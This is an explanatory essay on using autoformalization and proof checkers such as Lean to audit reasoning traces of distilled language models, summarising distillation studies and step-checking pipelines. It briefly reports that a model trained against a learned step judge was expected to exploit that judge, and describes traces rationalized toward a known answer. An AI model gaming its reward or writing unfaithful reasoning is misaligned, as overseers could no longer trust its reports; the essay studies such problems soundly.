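# Can autoformalization reliably audit the written reasoning of distilled models?

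## Distillation, written reasoning and formal proof checking

Distillation trains a small language model, the student, on text from a stronger model, the teacher. For subjects that require multi-step reasoning, such as mathematics and medicine, that text usually consists of worked solutions. Autoformalization uses a language model to translate ordinary-language reasoning into a formal language that software can check. Researchers developed the two techniques separately, but they could be combined to audit a student's written reasoning by translating each line into formal language and using a proof checker to find the lines that are wrong.

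Such an audit would be useful because a distilled model's answers can improve while its written reasoning gets worse. In *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning*, Jiang, Peng and colleagues (2026) distilled a small model on US medical licensing questions. Its accuracy by majority vote rose from 74.7% to 84.1%, but the share of its reasoning steps that a judging model flagged as factually wrong also rose, from 30.6% to 50.3%.

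### Traces, teachers and students

Before they answer, reasoning models write a trace, or chain of thought, which can be thousands of words long. A step is a part of the trace that draws a conclusion from earlier statements, such as "So the width is 4". A remark like "let me try another approach" is not a step because it doesn't draw a conclusion.

The best-documented teacher is DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes training a precursor, R1-Zero, by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behavior earns a reward. The model earned one reward for a correct final answer and another for placing its reasoning between the right pair of tags. Neither reward depended on what the reasoning said. R1 went through further stages, with extra rewards for things like keeping to one language, but the developers kept the same rule-based scheme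 for mathematics, code and logic, so training never tested the teacher's reasoning traces line by line.

Distilling such a teacher into students is simple. As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes it, R1, with 671 billion parameters, generates long solutions to a large set of problems, and the developers keep only the correct ones and fine-tune smaller existing models on them. Fine-tuning here means further training on the text itself, so that the student becomes more likely to write the next word the teacher wrote. *Learning from Partial Chain-of-Thought via Truncated-Reasoning Self-Distillation* (Silvestri and Cetin, 2026) mentions both this usual method and a variant in which the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities over possible next words. According to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), DeepSeek used roughly 800,000 samples to make students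 as small as 1.5 billion parameters.

Distillation works very well, at least by the usual measure. On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition with numerical answers, a distilled 32-billion-parameter model scored 72.6%, while a model of the same size that DeepSeek trained directly by reinforcement learning scored 47.0%. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) includes this comparison in its reconstruction of the project's decisions.

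The weak point of the recipe is what it counts as "correct". Jiang and colleagues collected two teacher traces for each of 10,178 training questions. The teacher first worked without the answer key, and they kept a trace if its final answer matched the key. Where too few traces matched, they showed the teacher the right option and asked it to reason toward that option. These rationalizations made up 870 of the 20,356 traces. They then trained the student to imitate the text of the traces, giving every sentence equal weight.

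A filter of this kind checks only the final answer of each trace. Suppose a problem says that a real number x satisfies x² = 9 and asks for x⁴ + x². A teacher writes: "Since x² = 9, x = 3. So x⁴ + x² = 81 + 9 = 90." The trace passes because the answer is right, but the first step is wrong because x could also be −3. The error doesn't change the answer only because x appears in even powers. A student trained on this trace may learn to drop negative roots. The filter is even weaker on multiple-choice questions, where a trace that amounts to a guess among four options will pass one time in four.

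DeepSeek dropped the idea of rewarding reasoning steps directly. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* reports that DeepSeek's researchers found it hard to define a single step in general reasoning and to judge whether an intermediate step is correct. They also expected a model trained against a learned judge of steps to exploit the judge's weaknesses. These problems make a proof checker look attractive, because its standard of correctness comes from logic and fluent writing does not affect its result.

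### What Lean checks

Lean is a proof assistant, a program in which people or other programs write mathematical statements and proofs. It accepts only proofs that follow its rules. Its reliability comes from a small kernel that, according to the Lean reference manual, only checks proof terms (proofs with every inference spelled out). Users usually generate these terms with short commands called tactics. A bug in a tactic does not threaten soundness because the kernel still checks the terms it produces. Some audits instead use an SMT solver, such as Z3, which decides whether a set of logical and arithmetical formulas can all be true together.

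The faulty step about x looks like this in Lean, with Mathlib, the standard library of formal mathematics, loaded:

```lean
theorem step (x : ℝ) (h : x ^ 2 = 9) : x = 3 := by
  sorry
```

The first parenthesis introduces a real number x. The second gives the premise x² = 9, labeled h. The conclusion, x = 3, follows the colon. The proof should follow "by", but in its place is "sorry", which Mathlib's manual describes as a temporary placeholder for an incomplete proof. Lean gives a warning about "sorry" but otherwise accepts the file.

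When Lean accepts a statement with "sorry" in place of a proof, it has checked only that the statement is well formed, meaning that its symbols exist and fit together. The statement above is well formed but false. To settle a statement, someone has to replace "sorry" with a proof or prove the negation, which here takes only the counterexample x = −3. Cheating by leaving "sorry" in an earlier lemma is easy to detect, because a single command lists every axiom a theorem depends on, including the one behind "sorry".

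None of this checks what the statement means. The manual's chapter on validating proofs tells users to distinguish whether a theorem has a valid proof from what its statement says. Lean's documentation then describes increasingly strict checks. Even the strictest, which rebuilds a suspect proof in isolation and compares it with a trusted copy of the statement, assumes that the copy was written correctly. In the example, if the translator adds the premise that x is greater than 0, the theorem becomes true and easy to prove. Lean then correctly certifies it, even though the student never made that claim.

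A mistake in formalization can also make a statement false when the original may be true, and experts make such mistakes too. In *h1*, Moalla, Rammal and colleagues (2026) ran an automated system on 236 targets from a public collection of formally stated research conjectures. For several of them, it found short disproofs that had nothing to do with the real conjectures. For example, the formal version of the four-dimensional smooth Poincaré conjecture omitted a standard hypothesis that excludes certain pathological spaces, which made the statement false.

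### Translating and proving

Mensfelt, Tena Cucala and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Common Framework for Autoformalization*, define formalization as turning an expression in an informal language into a well-formed expression in a formal language that is equivalent in meaning, according to some criterion E. Autoformalization is formalization done by a computing system. They distinguish E from a second criterion, V, which a computer can run to approximate E. Lean can test whether a translation is well formed, but no program can directly test E, because one side of the comparison is in ordinary language. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI-driven formal mathematics, treats autoformalization as a specification task and warns that software can accept a statement that mistranslates its source.

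Translating a statement is different from translating a proof. For the step above, the statement consists of the premise x² = 9 and the conclusion x = 3. The proof would be the student's reasons for getting from one to the other, which a trace often omits. Even a full written solution rarely includes enough detail. Zhou, Staats and colleagues (2024), in *Don't Trust*, found that direct translations of correct solutions could fail because both people and models skip low-level steps that a proof assistant requires. They instead had a language model write a formal sketch of the main steps and used an automated theorem prover to fill the gaps.

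An audit therefore involves a translator and a prover, though one language model may do both jobs. The translator writes a reasoning step as a formal statement. The prover searches for a proof of that statement or its negation, and the kernel checks any proof it finds. The audit then classes the step as proved, refuted, unresolved or untranslated. The kernel rejects the prover's invalid proofs, but it cannot detect when the translator's statement differs in meaning from the original step.

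The term "autoformalization" dates from 2018, and by 2022 large language models could perfectly translate about a quarter of a set of competition problems into the language of Isabelle, another proof assistant. Zhou and colleagues were the first to apply the technique to a model's own written solutions. They sampled 64 solutions to each problem, kept those whose formal versions Isabelle could verify, and took the most common answer among them. This beat plain majority voting by more than 12% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Their goal was to improve answers, which is less demanding than auditing steps, but they had already noticed that a language model can translate an incorrect statement into a correct one.

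Provers have since become very strong. The system of Moalla and colleagues, from October 2026, gives a general-purpose language model an efficient interface to Lean and keeps it working after failed attempts. With OpenAI's GPT-5.5, it proved 670 of the 672 problems in PutnamBench, a collection from the main North American undergraduate competition, in a single run per problem. It proved the other two with eight further attempts at each, after the benchmark's maintainers had corrected faulty statements. With a later model, it solved all six problems of the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad and settled eight problems listed as open in the collection they came from. The system also works well with an inexpensive open-weight model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, which solved 598 of the 672 PutnamBench problems at an estimated $1.08 per problem.

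A typical step in a student's trace is far easier than a Putnam problem, so the prover is probably no longer what limits an audit of such steps. But in all of these results the prover was given the formal statement, so they give little information about how well a translator would formalize a student's muddled sentence.

### The case for the audit

It is reasonable to hope that autoformalization can audit written reasoning. *Autoformalization in the Era of Large Language Models* (2025) points out that language models write persuasively enough that readers have trouble telling valid reasoning from subtle but critical errors. The result of a formal check does not depend on how a passage sounds. *Safe* (2025) offers a workable procedure that turns each step of a solution into its own Lean statement, with the earlier line as the premise and the new line as the thing to prove. But the claim that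 autoformalization can audit distilled models requires all of the following.

1. The errors that distillation introduces appear in the trace as steps that are false or do not follow from what came before. If the student's fault lies in something it left out, or if the written reasoning has little to do with how the model reached its answer, there may be no bad sentence to find.

2. A formal language can state those steps. Algebra poses little difficulty. A claim about how a kidney concentrates urine needs a vocabulary and a stock of medical premises that Mathlib does not contain. *Safe* makes allowance for this even in mathematics, by instructing its translator to recognize steps that need no validation or that may exceed what Lean can handle.

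3. Translation preserves the error, so that a wrong step becomes a false formal statement. This is where the extra premise x > 0 would do its harm. A language model has learned from a great deal of correct mathematics, and the nearest sensible statement to a wrong one is often true.

4. The verdict reflects the original step. A prover can run out of time on a true statement, and it can also prove one by a route, or from background facts, that would not have justified the student's inference.

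5. Flagged steps matter. A trace may contain a slip that the model corrects two lines later, or one on which nothing depends. How much a surviving error matters varies with the use of the trace. A doctor may read it as a justification, while a developer may want it as training data for the next student.

A reliable audit must miss few errors and raise few false alarms, and a single accuracy figure can hide a failure of either kind. For an audit to catch a wrong step, it must be possible to state the step formally, the translation must preserve the error, and the prover must refute the result. If each of these had a 90% chance, given the ones before it, the audit would catch 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%, of the wrong steps.

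False alarms accumulate over the steps of a trace. If the audit wrongly flags 5% of sound steps, independently of one another, a flawless ten-step trace has a 40% chance of getting at least one flag. An auditor who counts unresolved steps as suspect will raise more false alarms but miss fewer mistakes than one who lets them pass.

Auditing distillation also requires comparing a student with the model it was before training. For this comparison, both rates should be roughly the same for the two models, but they may not be. Jiang and colleagues observed that their original model used numbered scaffolding more often, while the distilled one wrote smoother prose. If the translator repaired errors more readily in smooth prose, the distilled model would look better than it is, even with a perfect proof checker.

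## Errors that distillation adds to written reasoning

Every small model makes mistakes, so identifying the errors that distillation adds requires comparing the same model before and after training. Jiang and colleagues made this comparison in medicine and then tested how far the result generalized.

### The medical audit

Their student was Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters, and the teacher was DeepSeek-V3.2. They gave the original and distilled models the same 1,273 test questions and took one trace per question from each. They split each trace into steps at numbered items or paragraph breaks, then gave each step separately to a judging model, Kimi-K2.6. They also gave the judge the question, the options and the right answer, but not the rest of the trace, so that a convincing overall argument could not lead it to accept a false step. They told it to ignore tone and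 confidence and to label the step's factual content correct, wrong or uncertain.

The judge's rates of 30.6% before distillation and 50.3% afterward exclude uncertain steps. A step can contain several claims, and one false claim is enough to flag it, so the 50.3% rate does not mean that half of the student's medical claims were false. Distillation shortened the average trace from 8.8 steps to 7.0, but the number of flagged steps per trace still rose from about 2.4 to 3.2. The judge flagged only 17.3% of the teacher's steps, so the student did not simply inherit its teacher's error rate.

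In one example, both models considered option C and chose the right answer. The original model's step about option C was correct, but the distilled model's step wrongly treated an impaired ability to dilute urine as an impaired ability to concentrate it.

The student's answers improved anyway, mostly because of how majority voting works. Its accuracy on a single attempt rose from 72.9% to 76.3%, while its accuracy by majority vote over 64 answers to each question rose from 74.7% to 84.1%. Distillation changed the majority answer from wrong to right on 159 questions and from right to wrong on 40. On 123 of the 159, the right option had already been the original model's second choice, so a modest shift among the four options was enough to change the winner. The vote counted only the final answers, regardless of whether the medical claims in the traces were true.

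Because a language model may be unreliable on medicine, two clinical experts independently labeled 450 steps without knowing which model had written them. After adjustment for how the researchers chose the sample, the first expert's labels gave error rates of 22.8% for the original model's steps and 35.8% for the distilled model's. The second expert's labels gave 23.7% and 36.6%. The experts agreed on 81.6% of the labels, and both considered nearly all of the distilled model's errors medically false or clinically critical. The increase of about 13 percentage points in both experts' labels is large, though smaller than the increase found by the language model judge.

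Jiang and colleagues also tested whether the judge was reacting to style. They used Kimi-K2.6 to rewrite the original model's steps as fluent prose and the distilled model's as a numbered outline, and the gap remained, at 26.1% for the original model and 47.7% for the distilled one. It also remained when they hid the right answer from the judge. Two smaller judging models gave gaps in the same direction, of about 8 to 14 points, so the size of the effect depends on the judge.

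On the 784 questions where both models' traces ended in the right answer, the judge flagged 37.5% of the distilled model's steps and 22.1% of the original model's, so wrong answers do not explain the result either.

The 870 training traces that the teacher wrote after seeing the right option made up 4.3% of the training data but accounted for about a quarter of the average increase per question. When the researchers retrained the student without them, that increase, measured on 500 questions, fell from 16.0 to 11.8 points.

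### Larger students, other subjects and a weaker student

The table shows the same comparison for other students and subjects. In each row, the first number is from before distillation and the second is from after.

| Student and test | Accuracy in one attempt | Steps flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, medicine | 72.9% to 76.3% | 30.6% to 50.3% |
| Qwen3-14B, medicine | 74.6% to 80.8% | 31.5% to 37.9% |
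| Qwen3-32B, medicine | 81.8% to 84.2% | 22.8% to 30.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, medicine | 66.8% to 73.6% | 31.2% to 45.5% |
| Mistral-7B, medicine | 48.6% to 67.6% | 56.5% to 49.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, GSM8K | 92.4% to 92.6% | 6.7% to 11.3% |
| Qwen3-8B, ARC-Challenge | 92.6% to 94.6% | 9.2% to 8.6% |

The larger students also got worse, but by less. GSM8K matters most for a formal audit because its grade-school word problems consist of arithmetic and simple algebra that can be expressed in Lean or an SMT solver. On GSM8K, 8.8% of the steps in the teacher's traces were flagged, compared with 6.7% for the original model, and the distilled student's traces were worse than both. Jiang and colleagues do not count this as a repeat of the medical result, because in medicine the teacher wrote cleaner traces than the student.

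The GSM8K increase is also less certain than it looks from the percentages. The judge flagged almost the same number of steps for both models, 781 for the original and 818 for the distilled one, and the rate rose because the distilled traces contained fewer steps. The judge was uncertain about 80 steps from the original model and 1,125 from the distilled one. If all the uncertain steps were correct, the gap would be 3.1 points, and if all of them were wrong, it would be 15.9. Settling those 1,125 steps would be a good use for a proof checker. But the gap among the steps the judge decided is only 4.6 points, so a formal audit whose false-alarm rate differed by five points between the two models could create or hide an effect of that size.

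On ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice grade-school science questions, the researchers found no clear change. The rate fell by 0.6 points across all steps but rose by 1.1 points when they averaged it question by question. Mistral-7B, a weaker model, improved in both answers and steps. However, the judge marked 14.9% of the model's steps as uncertain after distillation and almost none before. If all of those steps were wrong, the improvement in steps would disappear.

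Jiang and colleagues suggest that the danger arises when a short answer is weak evidence about the long explanation behind it, and when the student can imitate an expert's style but lacks the expert's knowledge. Explanations on ARC-Challenge are short and closely tied to the answer, and Mistral-7B still had basic skills to learn. This account fits all the cases, but these cases differ from the medical setting in several ways at once, and the researchers trained each student only once.

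### Separating new errors from old ones

In the medical audit, about three-fifths of the distilled student's error rate was present before training. The remaining two-fifths is a net figure, because distillation can remove some errors while adding others. We also can't tell from this figure which steps went wrong because of distillation.

One possible cause is that learning new facts makes a model less accurate on facts it already knew. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on a mix of facts they already knew and facts they did not. As the models learned the new facts, their accuracy on other facts they had known fell by about 15 points. Accuracy stayed stable when the training set contained only known facts. The cause seems to be interference between similar names. After learning that a fictional city called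 Bergadena is in Greece, a model made errors about real cities such as Milan, but attaching the same fact to a random code did not cause such errors.

A strong teacher's medical traces probably contain many facts that an 8-billion-parameter student does not know, so the same thing could happen in distillation. This would fit Jiang and colleagues' finding that the judge flagged 41.1% of the student's steps, instead of 50.3%, when the teacher was the weaker Qwen3-14B. But Kaplan and colleagues trained on short questions and answers, so their experiment does not show that this happens when a student learns from long traces.

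*Where Did This Sentence Come From?* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for tracing the origin of each sentence in a distilled model's response. The method compares the probabilities that the teacher, the original student and the distilled student give the sentence. If the teacher's probability is much higher than the original student's, the method attributes the sentence to the teacher. If those two probabilities are similar but the distilled student's is different, usually higher, the method classes the sentence as an existing habit that distillation has strengthened.

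These two classes made up more than 70% of sentences on average. In the smaller distilled models, strengthened habits were more common in responses with wrong answers. Distillation can therefore strengthen the student's own bad habits and add errors that the teacher never made. Liu and colleagues classified whole responses rather than wrong steps, but an auditor could apply their method to each flagged step.

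Studies outside medicine also found more errors after distillation, though they concern answers to factual questions more than written steps. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) found much higher rates of false answers or judgments on three benchmarks for models trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces. A manual check of 200 cases from one benchmark traced most of the errors to incorrect reasoning steps. *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (2025) found that distillation alone increased false statements, while fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning generally reduced them. The problem may therefore be ending training with distillation, rather than long traces as such.

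### Traces written toward a known answer

Researchers still show the teacher the correct answer, as Jiang and colleagues did for some questions. A prompt in *Beyond the Answer* (2026) gives the teacher a student's faulty draft and the correct answer, and instructs it not to invent facts to justify that answer.

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models*, measured the harm from showing a model the answer when it writes reasoning traces for training. They had Qwen3-8B solve 935 mathematics problems in two ways. For one set of traces, it saw only the problem. For the other, it also saw the answer and was asked for reasoning that arrives at it. They kept only traces with the right final answer and trained a separate copy of Qwen3-8B on each set.

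The copy trained on ordinary traces scored 95.1% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, almost the same as the model's score before training. The copy trained on traces written toward the answer scored 78.9%, which is 16.2 points lower. On harder problems from the AIME, the copies scored 71.7% and 44.4%, respectively. The second set of traces was shorter, but length did not cause the gap, because a copy trained on ordinary traces cut to the same length still scored 95.0%.

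Most of the harm came from asking the model to work toward the answer. The loss fell to 4.3 points when the model could see the answer but was told to derive it first, and to about one point when the instructions were more neutral. Lee and colleagues then trained a student on the traces that stated the answer within the first fifth of the reasoning, and it scored 64.2%. Deleting the line in which each trace first gave the answer raised the score to 88.8%.

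Lee and colleagues measured answers and found no reliable loss on two multiple-choice benchmarks. In the medical audit, traces written toward the answer did harm on multiple-choice questions, but Jiang and colleagues were measuring reasoning steps. Such traces may therefore make the written reasoning worse without making multiple-choice answers less accurate.

But the medical result can't be fully explained by the student picking an answer first and then justifying it. Jiang and colleagues also measured how probable the student's eventual answer was before the student had written any reasoning. Distillation lowered this probability from 0.75 to 0.64, whereas they would expect it to rise if the student were picking its answer first.

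### Training on traces with wrong answers

Training on traces with wrong answers can also help a student model. Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, compared students trained only on traces with right answers with students trained only on traces with wrong ones. They had Qwen3-4B write 16 solutions to each of 3,000 problems and sorted the solutions by final answer, which gave 22,222 right and 25,778 wrong. They then trained four models separately on each group.

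On five mathematics benchmarks, the students trained on wrong traces reached 97.7% of the accuracy of those trained on right ones. The students had some of that accuracy before training, but the wrong traces still improved it 94.7% as much as the right ones did. With the standard training method, for example, Qwen3-4B-Base's accuracy rose from 19.1% to 42.8% after training on right traces and to 43.2% after training on wrong ones.

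A trace with a wrong final answer can still contain mostly good reasoning. One of the problems asks for the product

$$\frac{8}{4}\cdot\frac{12}{8}\cdot\frac{16}{12}\cdots\frac{2008}{2004}.$$

Each factor equals (k+1)/k, with k running from 1 to 501, so almost everything cancels, leaving 502. The wrong trace ran k from 2 to 502, cancelled correctly, and arrived at 503/2. Yu and colleagues argue that student models mainly learn this kind of organized working, and much less the particular facts in the traces. They acknowledge that many of their wrong traces were nearly correct, so the result shows that student models can learn from traces with local mistakes, but not that they can learn from nonsense.

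Two other studies support them. *Shape of Thought* (2025) found that model-written traces with wrong answers could train a model better than correct traces written by people, perhaps because they were closer to what the model would have written itself. *Hint Tuning* (2026) compared training on 1,000 traces with training on only the 421 that had right answers. The model scored 50.0% on the 2025 AIME with the full set and 43.3% with the filtered set. The filter had mostly removed long attempts at hard problems. The *Hint Tuning* result is weaker evidence, because the full set was more than twice as large and the difference in scores amounts to two problems out of 30.

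All three studies measured answers. *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2025) examined the written steps, using questions about short texts for which a simple rule could generate and check each step. The researchers trained some student models on correct steps and others on deliberately wrong steps, always followed by the right answer.

On questions about events that overlap in time, Llama-3.1-8B answered 82.0% correctly after training on correct steps and 79.3% after training on wrong ones. But the share of its traces that correctly identified how the events were related in time was 60.0% after training on correct steps and 21.6% after training on wrong ones. A smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, even gave better answers after training on wrong steps. Training on wrong steps can therefore make a student's written reasoning much less accurate with little effect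 on its answers.

How to filter teacher traces therefore depends on what the student is for. Developers who want only correct answers may lose useful data by discarding every trace that ends in a wrong one. If they also want reliable reasoning, checking the final answer is not strict enough. On the questions that Jiang and colleagues' distilled student answered correctly, the judge still flagged 40.5% of its steps, compared with 50.3% overall. Training another student on those traces would pass on many of the errors.

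Checking each step would be better, and a formal audit might do this in mathematics. But the audit might miss traces that the teacher wrote toward an answer it already had, because every step in such a trace can be true. It is safer to withhold the answer from the teacher or, if that isn't possible, to tell the teacher to derive the answer first.

### Five kinds of error

False facts, invalid inferences and arithmetic slips leave a false or unsupported step in the trace, as the first premise of the case for the audit requires. A misread problem shows up as such a step only if the auditor compares the trace with the original question. An argument written backwards from the answer may contain no such step.

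| Kind of error | Example | False or unsupported step on the page? | Evidence that distillation adds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| False fact | Confusing two kidney defects | Yes | Strong in medicine |
| Invalid inference | "x² = 9, so x = 3" | Yes, if the check includes the premise | Some in GSM8K |
| Arithmetic slip | "81 + 9 = 80" | Yes | Some in GSM8K |
| Misread problem | Subtracting 4 pens instead of 4 boxes of pens | Only in comparison with the question | No direct before-and-after measurement |
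| Argument written backwards | Announcing the answer and then confirming it | Often not | Strong when the teacher's traces were written this way |

The evidence that distillation adds errors is strongest for false facts, but a formal audit is least suited to catching these because a proof checker has no medical knowledge of its own. Formal audits are most useful for invalid inferences and arithmetic slips. On GSM8K, Jiang and colleagues had their judge flag both under a single label, so their figures do not show how much each contributed to the increase.

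An invalid inference can also have a true conclusion. In "12 is divisible by 2, so it is divisible by 4," the conclusion is true but does not follow, since 6 is divisible by 2 but not by 4. An auditor who checks only the conclusion will miss the mistake.

Misreadings of the problem are harder to detect. Suppose Tom has five boxes of six pens and gives away four boxes. A student model that misses the word "boxes" may write "5 × 6 = 30" and "30 − 4 = 26". Both equations are true, but Tom has 6 pens left. If the audit takes its premises from the trace alone, it will find nothing wrong.

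Such errors may be common. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) found that, in grade-school mathematics, more than half of the invalid traces passed every check of syntax and arithmetic and failed only a check of how the quantities in the problem depend on one another. The model had learned from valid traces, so it was not copying bad examples. The gap between right answers and valid traces widened as problems became harder than those in training.

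A trace written backwards from the answer can pass even when the audit includes the whole question. Suppose a shirt costs $40 after a 20% discount, and the student model has to find the original price. It writes: "The original price is $50. The discount is $10, which leaves $40." A prover could confirm every sentence, including the first, because $50 is the only price that fits, but the trace doesn't show how to find that price. The students trained by Lee and colleagues picked up this habit. On MATH-500, where they could not see the answers, students trained on traces written toward a known answer stated their own answer early in 48.7% of traces, compared with 36.5% for students trained on ordinary traces.

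Omissions cause similar trouble. In *Hop, Skip, and Overthink*, Yadav, Nalawade and colleagues (2025) classified 1,080 responses to questions that require facts from several documents. One of their categories covers traces in which every step is correct but a necessary step is missing. They studied DeepSeek-R1 and four distilled models but did not test those four before distillation, so their results cannot show whether distillation makes omissions more common. To catch an omission, an auditor would have to check both that each step is sound and that the steps together establish the answer.

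## How a chain of thought is checked in a proof assistant

To catch both bad steps and missing ones, an auditor has to translate the prose into separate small theorems and record how they depend on one another. Several research groups have built systems that do at least part of this, and most use similar stages.

Suppose a student model has to solve 2x + 3 = 17 and writes "2x + 3 = 17, so 2x = 16, so x = 8." The right answer is 7. An audit should report that the first inference is wrong, because 2x should be 14, but that the second is valid, because if 2x were 16, x would be 8.

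### Splitting the trace into steps

*StepProof* (Hu, Grechuk and colleagues, 2025) treats each sentence as one step. The example is a single sentence containing two inferences, so this rule would produce one claim, that x = 8 follows from 2x + 3 = 17. A checker could refute that claim but could not show where the student went wrong. Splitting at periods and line breaks can also divide a text too finely. According to *Safe*, it leaves fragments and can even cut a decimal number in two. The *Safe* pipeline instead uses a language model to divide the trace, with instructions to change nothing, even where the answer is incorrect.

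The size of the steps also affects any comparison between models, as Jiang and colleagues' GSM8K figures showed, so a formal audit should count errors per trace as well as per step.

### Finding what each step depends on

The auditor then needs to know which earlier statements each step uses. A dependency graph records this, with a node for each statement and an arrow from each premise to the conclusion derived from it. In the example, one arrow runs from 2x + 3 = 17 to 2x = 16 and another from 2x = 16 to x = 8. No arrow runs from the original equation to x = 8, because the student did not derive x = 8 from it directly.

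*ProofFlow* (Cabral, Do and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to build such a graph for a written proof. For each node, the model records the original wording, the premises, and a restatement that makes sense on its own. A program then checks that the arrows never point backwards or form a loop, and that every statement except the final results is used later. If the graph fails, the language model has to repair it. An auditor would have to drop the requirement that every statement is used, because a reasoning trace, unlike a finished proof, may contain abandoned attempts.

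Letting every step use everything before it, as StepProof does, would be simpler, but one early mistake could then ruin the audit. The table shows how the choice of premises affects the result for the claim x = 8.

| Premises | Result for "x = 8" |
|---|---|
| 2x = 16 | Proved |
| 2x + 3 = 17 | Refuted by x = 7 |
| Both equations | Proved, but so is every other claim about x |

No number satisfies both equations, and in Lean anything follows from a contradiction. Given both, a prover could show that x = 8, that x = 100 or that x is not 8, so every step after the student's first error might pass. If the prover has only the original equation, it refutes both steps, although the mistake is only in the first. If it checks each step using only that step's stated premise, the audit finds the one inference that failed.

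"Proved" therefore means only that a step follows from its premises. Proving that x = 8 follows from 2x = 16 doesn't show that 8 solves the original equation. A trace establishes its answer only if the audit has proved every step leading to it.

Extra premises can also hide an error when the answer is right. Suppose the student had written "2x + 3 = 17, so 2x = 16, so x = 7", with two mistakes that cancel out. A prover that could use the original equation would prove x = 7 and pass the second step. If it could use only 2x = 16, it would refute that step.

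Cabral and colleagues saw a prover take this kind of shortcut in a correct proof that the square of an odd number leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 8. In the version of their system without a graph, the prover received each step together with all the earlier ones. For one step, it used an older result instead of the step just before, so it never tested the inference made in the proof.

Steps usually have few premises. Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving*, report that in almost all their formal solutions, no conclusion had more than four premises. By their formulas, checking 20 statements against only their premises means reading at most 80 statements, compared with 210 if each check covers everything so far.

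Isolating steps also helps when a language model is the judge. *Step-Level Elaboration Improves Natural Language Verification of Research-Level Mathematical Proofs* describes how plausible statements can mask subtle flaws when a model judges a whole proof at once. Jiang and colleagues hid the rest of the trace from their judge for a similar reason.

### Leaving out statements with nothing to prove

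A definition such as "Let w be the width" introduces a name and contains nothing to prove. ProofFlow translates definitions so that later steps can use them, but doesn't send them to the prover. Zhou and Zhang sort statements into facts, assumptions, definitions, theorems and conclusions, and their system checks the conclusions. The sorting can introduce mistakes. If a student misreads the problem and the system labels the misreading as a given fact, no later check will catch it.

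*Safe* gives its translator more discretion. The translator is prompted to skip simple, intuitive steps but to check every numerical operation. This saves work, but a fluent wrong inference can also look simple and intuitive, in which case it is never checked.

### Translating and compiling

The translator writes a Lean theorem for each remaining step:

```lean
theorem step1 (x : ℝ) (h : 2 * x + 3 = 17) : 2 * x = 16 := by
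  sorry

theorem step2 (x : ℝ) (h : 2 * x = 16) : x = 8 := by
  sorry
```

The student never wrote what kind of number x is, so the translator has to supply a type, here the real numbers. Both theorems are well formed, so both compile, although the first is false.

Some systems write the whole solution as one formal proof instead. By default, Isabelle stops at the first error in such a proof, so a mistake in one step would leave all the later ones unchecked. *StepProof* goes through the proof one sentence at a time and lets the user withdraw a failed step without losing the earlier ones. *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification* (2025) describes running Isabelle once for each step, with "sorry" in place of all the others.

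Compiling does not catch a silent correction, in which the translator turns a wrong step into a true statement, here by writing 14 where the student wrote 16. *HERMES* (Ospanov, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tries to prevent this with back-translation. It translates each compiled theorem back into ordinary language, and a language model compares the result with the original step. If the two differ, the system translates the step again, up to four times in the main experiments.

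### Proving, refuting and combining the verdicts

The second theorem needs a single tactic, `linarith`, which handles linear equations and inequalities. The first theorem is false, so the prover has to prove its negation:

```lean
theorem step1_refuted :
    ¬ ∀ x : ℝ, 2 * x + 3 = 17 → 2 * x = 16 := by
  intro h
  have h7 := h 7 (by norm_num)
  norm_num at h7
```

This proof assumes that the student's inference holds for every x and applies it to x = 7. The premise is true, since 2 × 7 + 3 = 17, so the inference would give 14 = 16, which is false.

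The prover must negate the whole theorem, not just its conclusion. For the earlier step "x² = 9, so x = 3", the counterexample x = −3 is enough to do this. If the prover instead tried to show that x² = 9 implies x ≠ 3, it would fail because x could be 3, and the audit would leave an invalid step unresolved.

HERMES looks for a proof and a refutation at the same time. ProofFlow tries to refute a step only after failing to prove it. *Safe* never tries to refute a step, and gives each one of four labels: no check needed, translation failed, proved, or translated but not proved. The student's first step would be labeled "translated but not proved", and so would a true statement that was too hard for the prover.

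In the example, step one is refuted and step two is proved, so the error is in step one. An auditor needs this list of verdicts together with the graph. The verdicts can be combined differently for other purposes. StepProof, for example, counts a solution as verified only if every step passes, though its interface lets a user put an unproved step on hold and continue as if it were true.

*Safe* feeds the sequence of labels to a very small neural network, which produces a score for the whole solution. It then combines this score with one from a process reward model, which is trained to estimate whether the steps so far are likely to lead to a correct answer. The combined score helps in choosing between solutions, but it doesn't show where an error is.

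### Results from five systems

The systems have different goals and the researchers tested them on different material, so the table below is not a ranking.

| System | Solutions checked | Main result | Steps not translated or not resolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Safe* | Five per problem from each of four models, on GSM8K, MATH-500 and CollegeMath | Llama 3.1 8B rose from 49.1% to 60.0% on MATH-500 | 29% without a Lean statement, 13% with a statement but no proof |
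| HERMES, by Ospanov and colleagues | Steps that Qwen3-8B, o3-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2 submitted while solving problems from four benchmarks | DeepSeek-V3.2 rose from 50.0% to 70.0% on the 2025 AIME | Among translated steps, 13% on MATH-500 and 24% on AIME had no proof |
| MATH-VF, by Zhou and Zhang | Solutions from four models on MATH-500, and the ProcessBench collection | Right verdict on 92.4% to 95.7% of MATH-500 solutions | Less than 10% of statements on MATH-500 |
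| StepProof, by Hu and colleagues | Correct reference solutions from GSM8K | 27.9% of solutions fully verified within ten attempts | No verified step at all in 50.5% of solutions |
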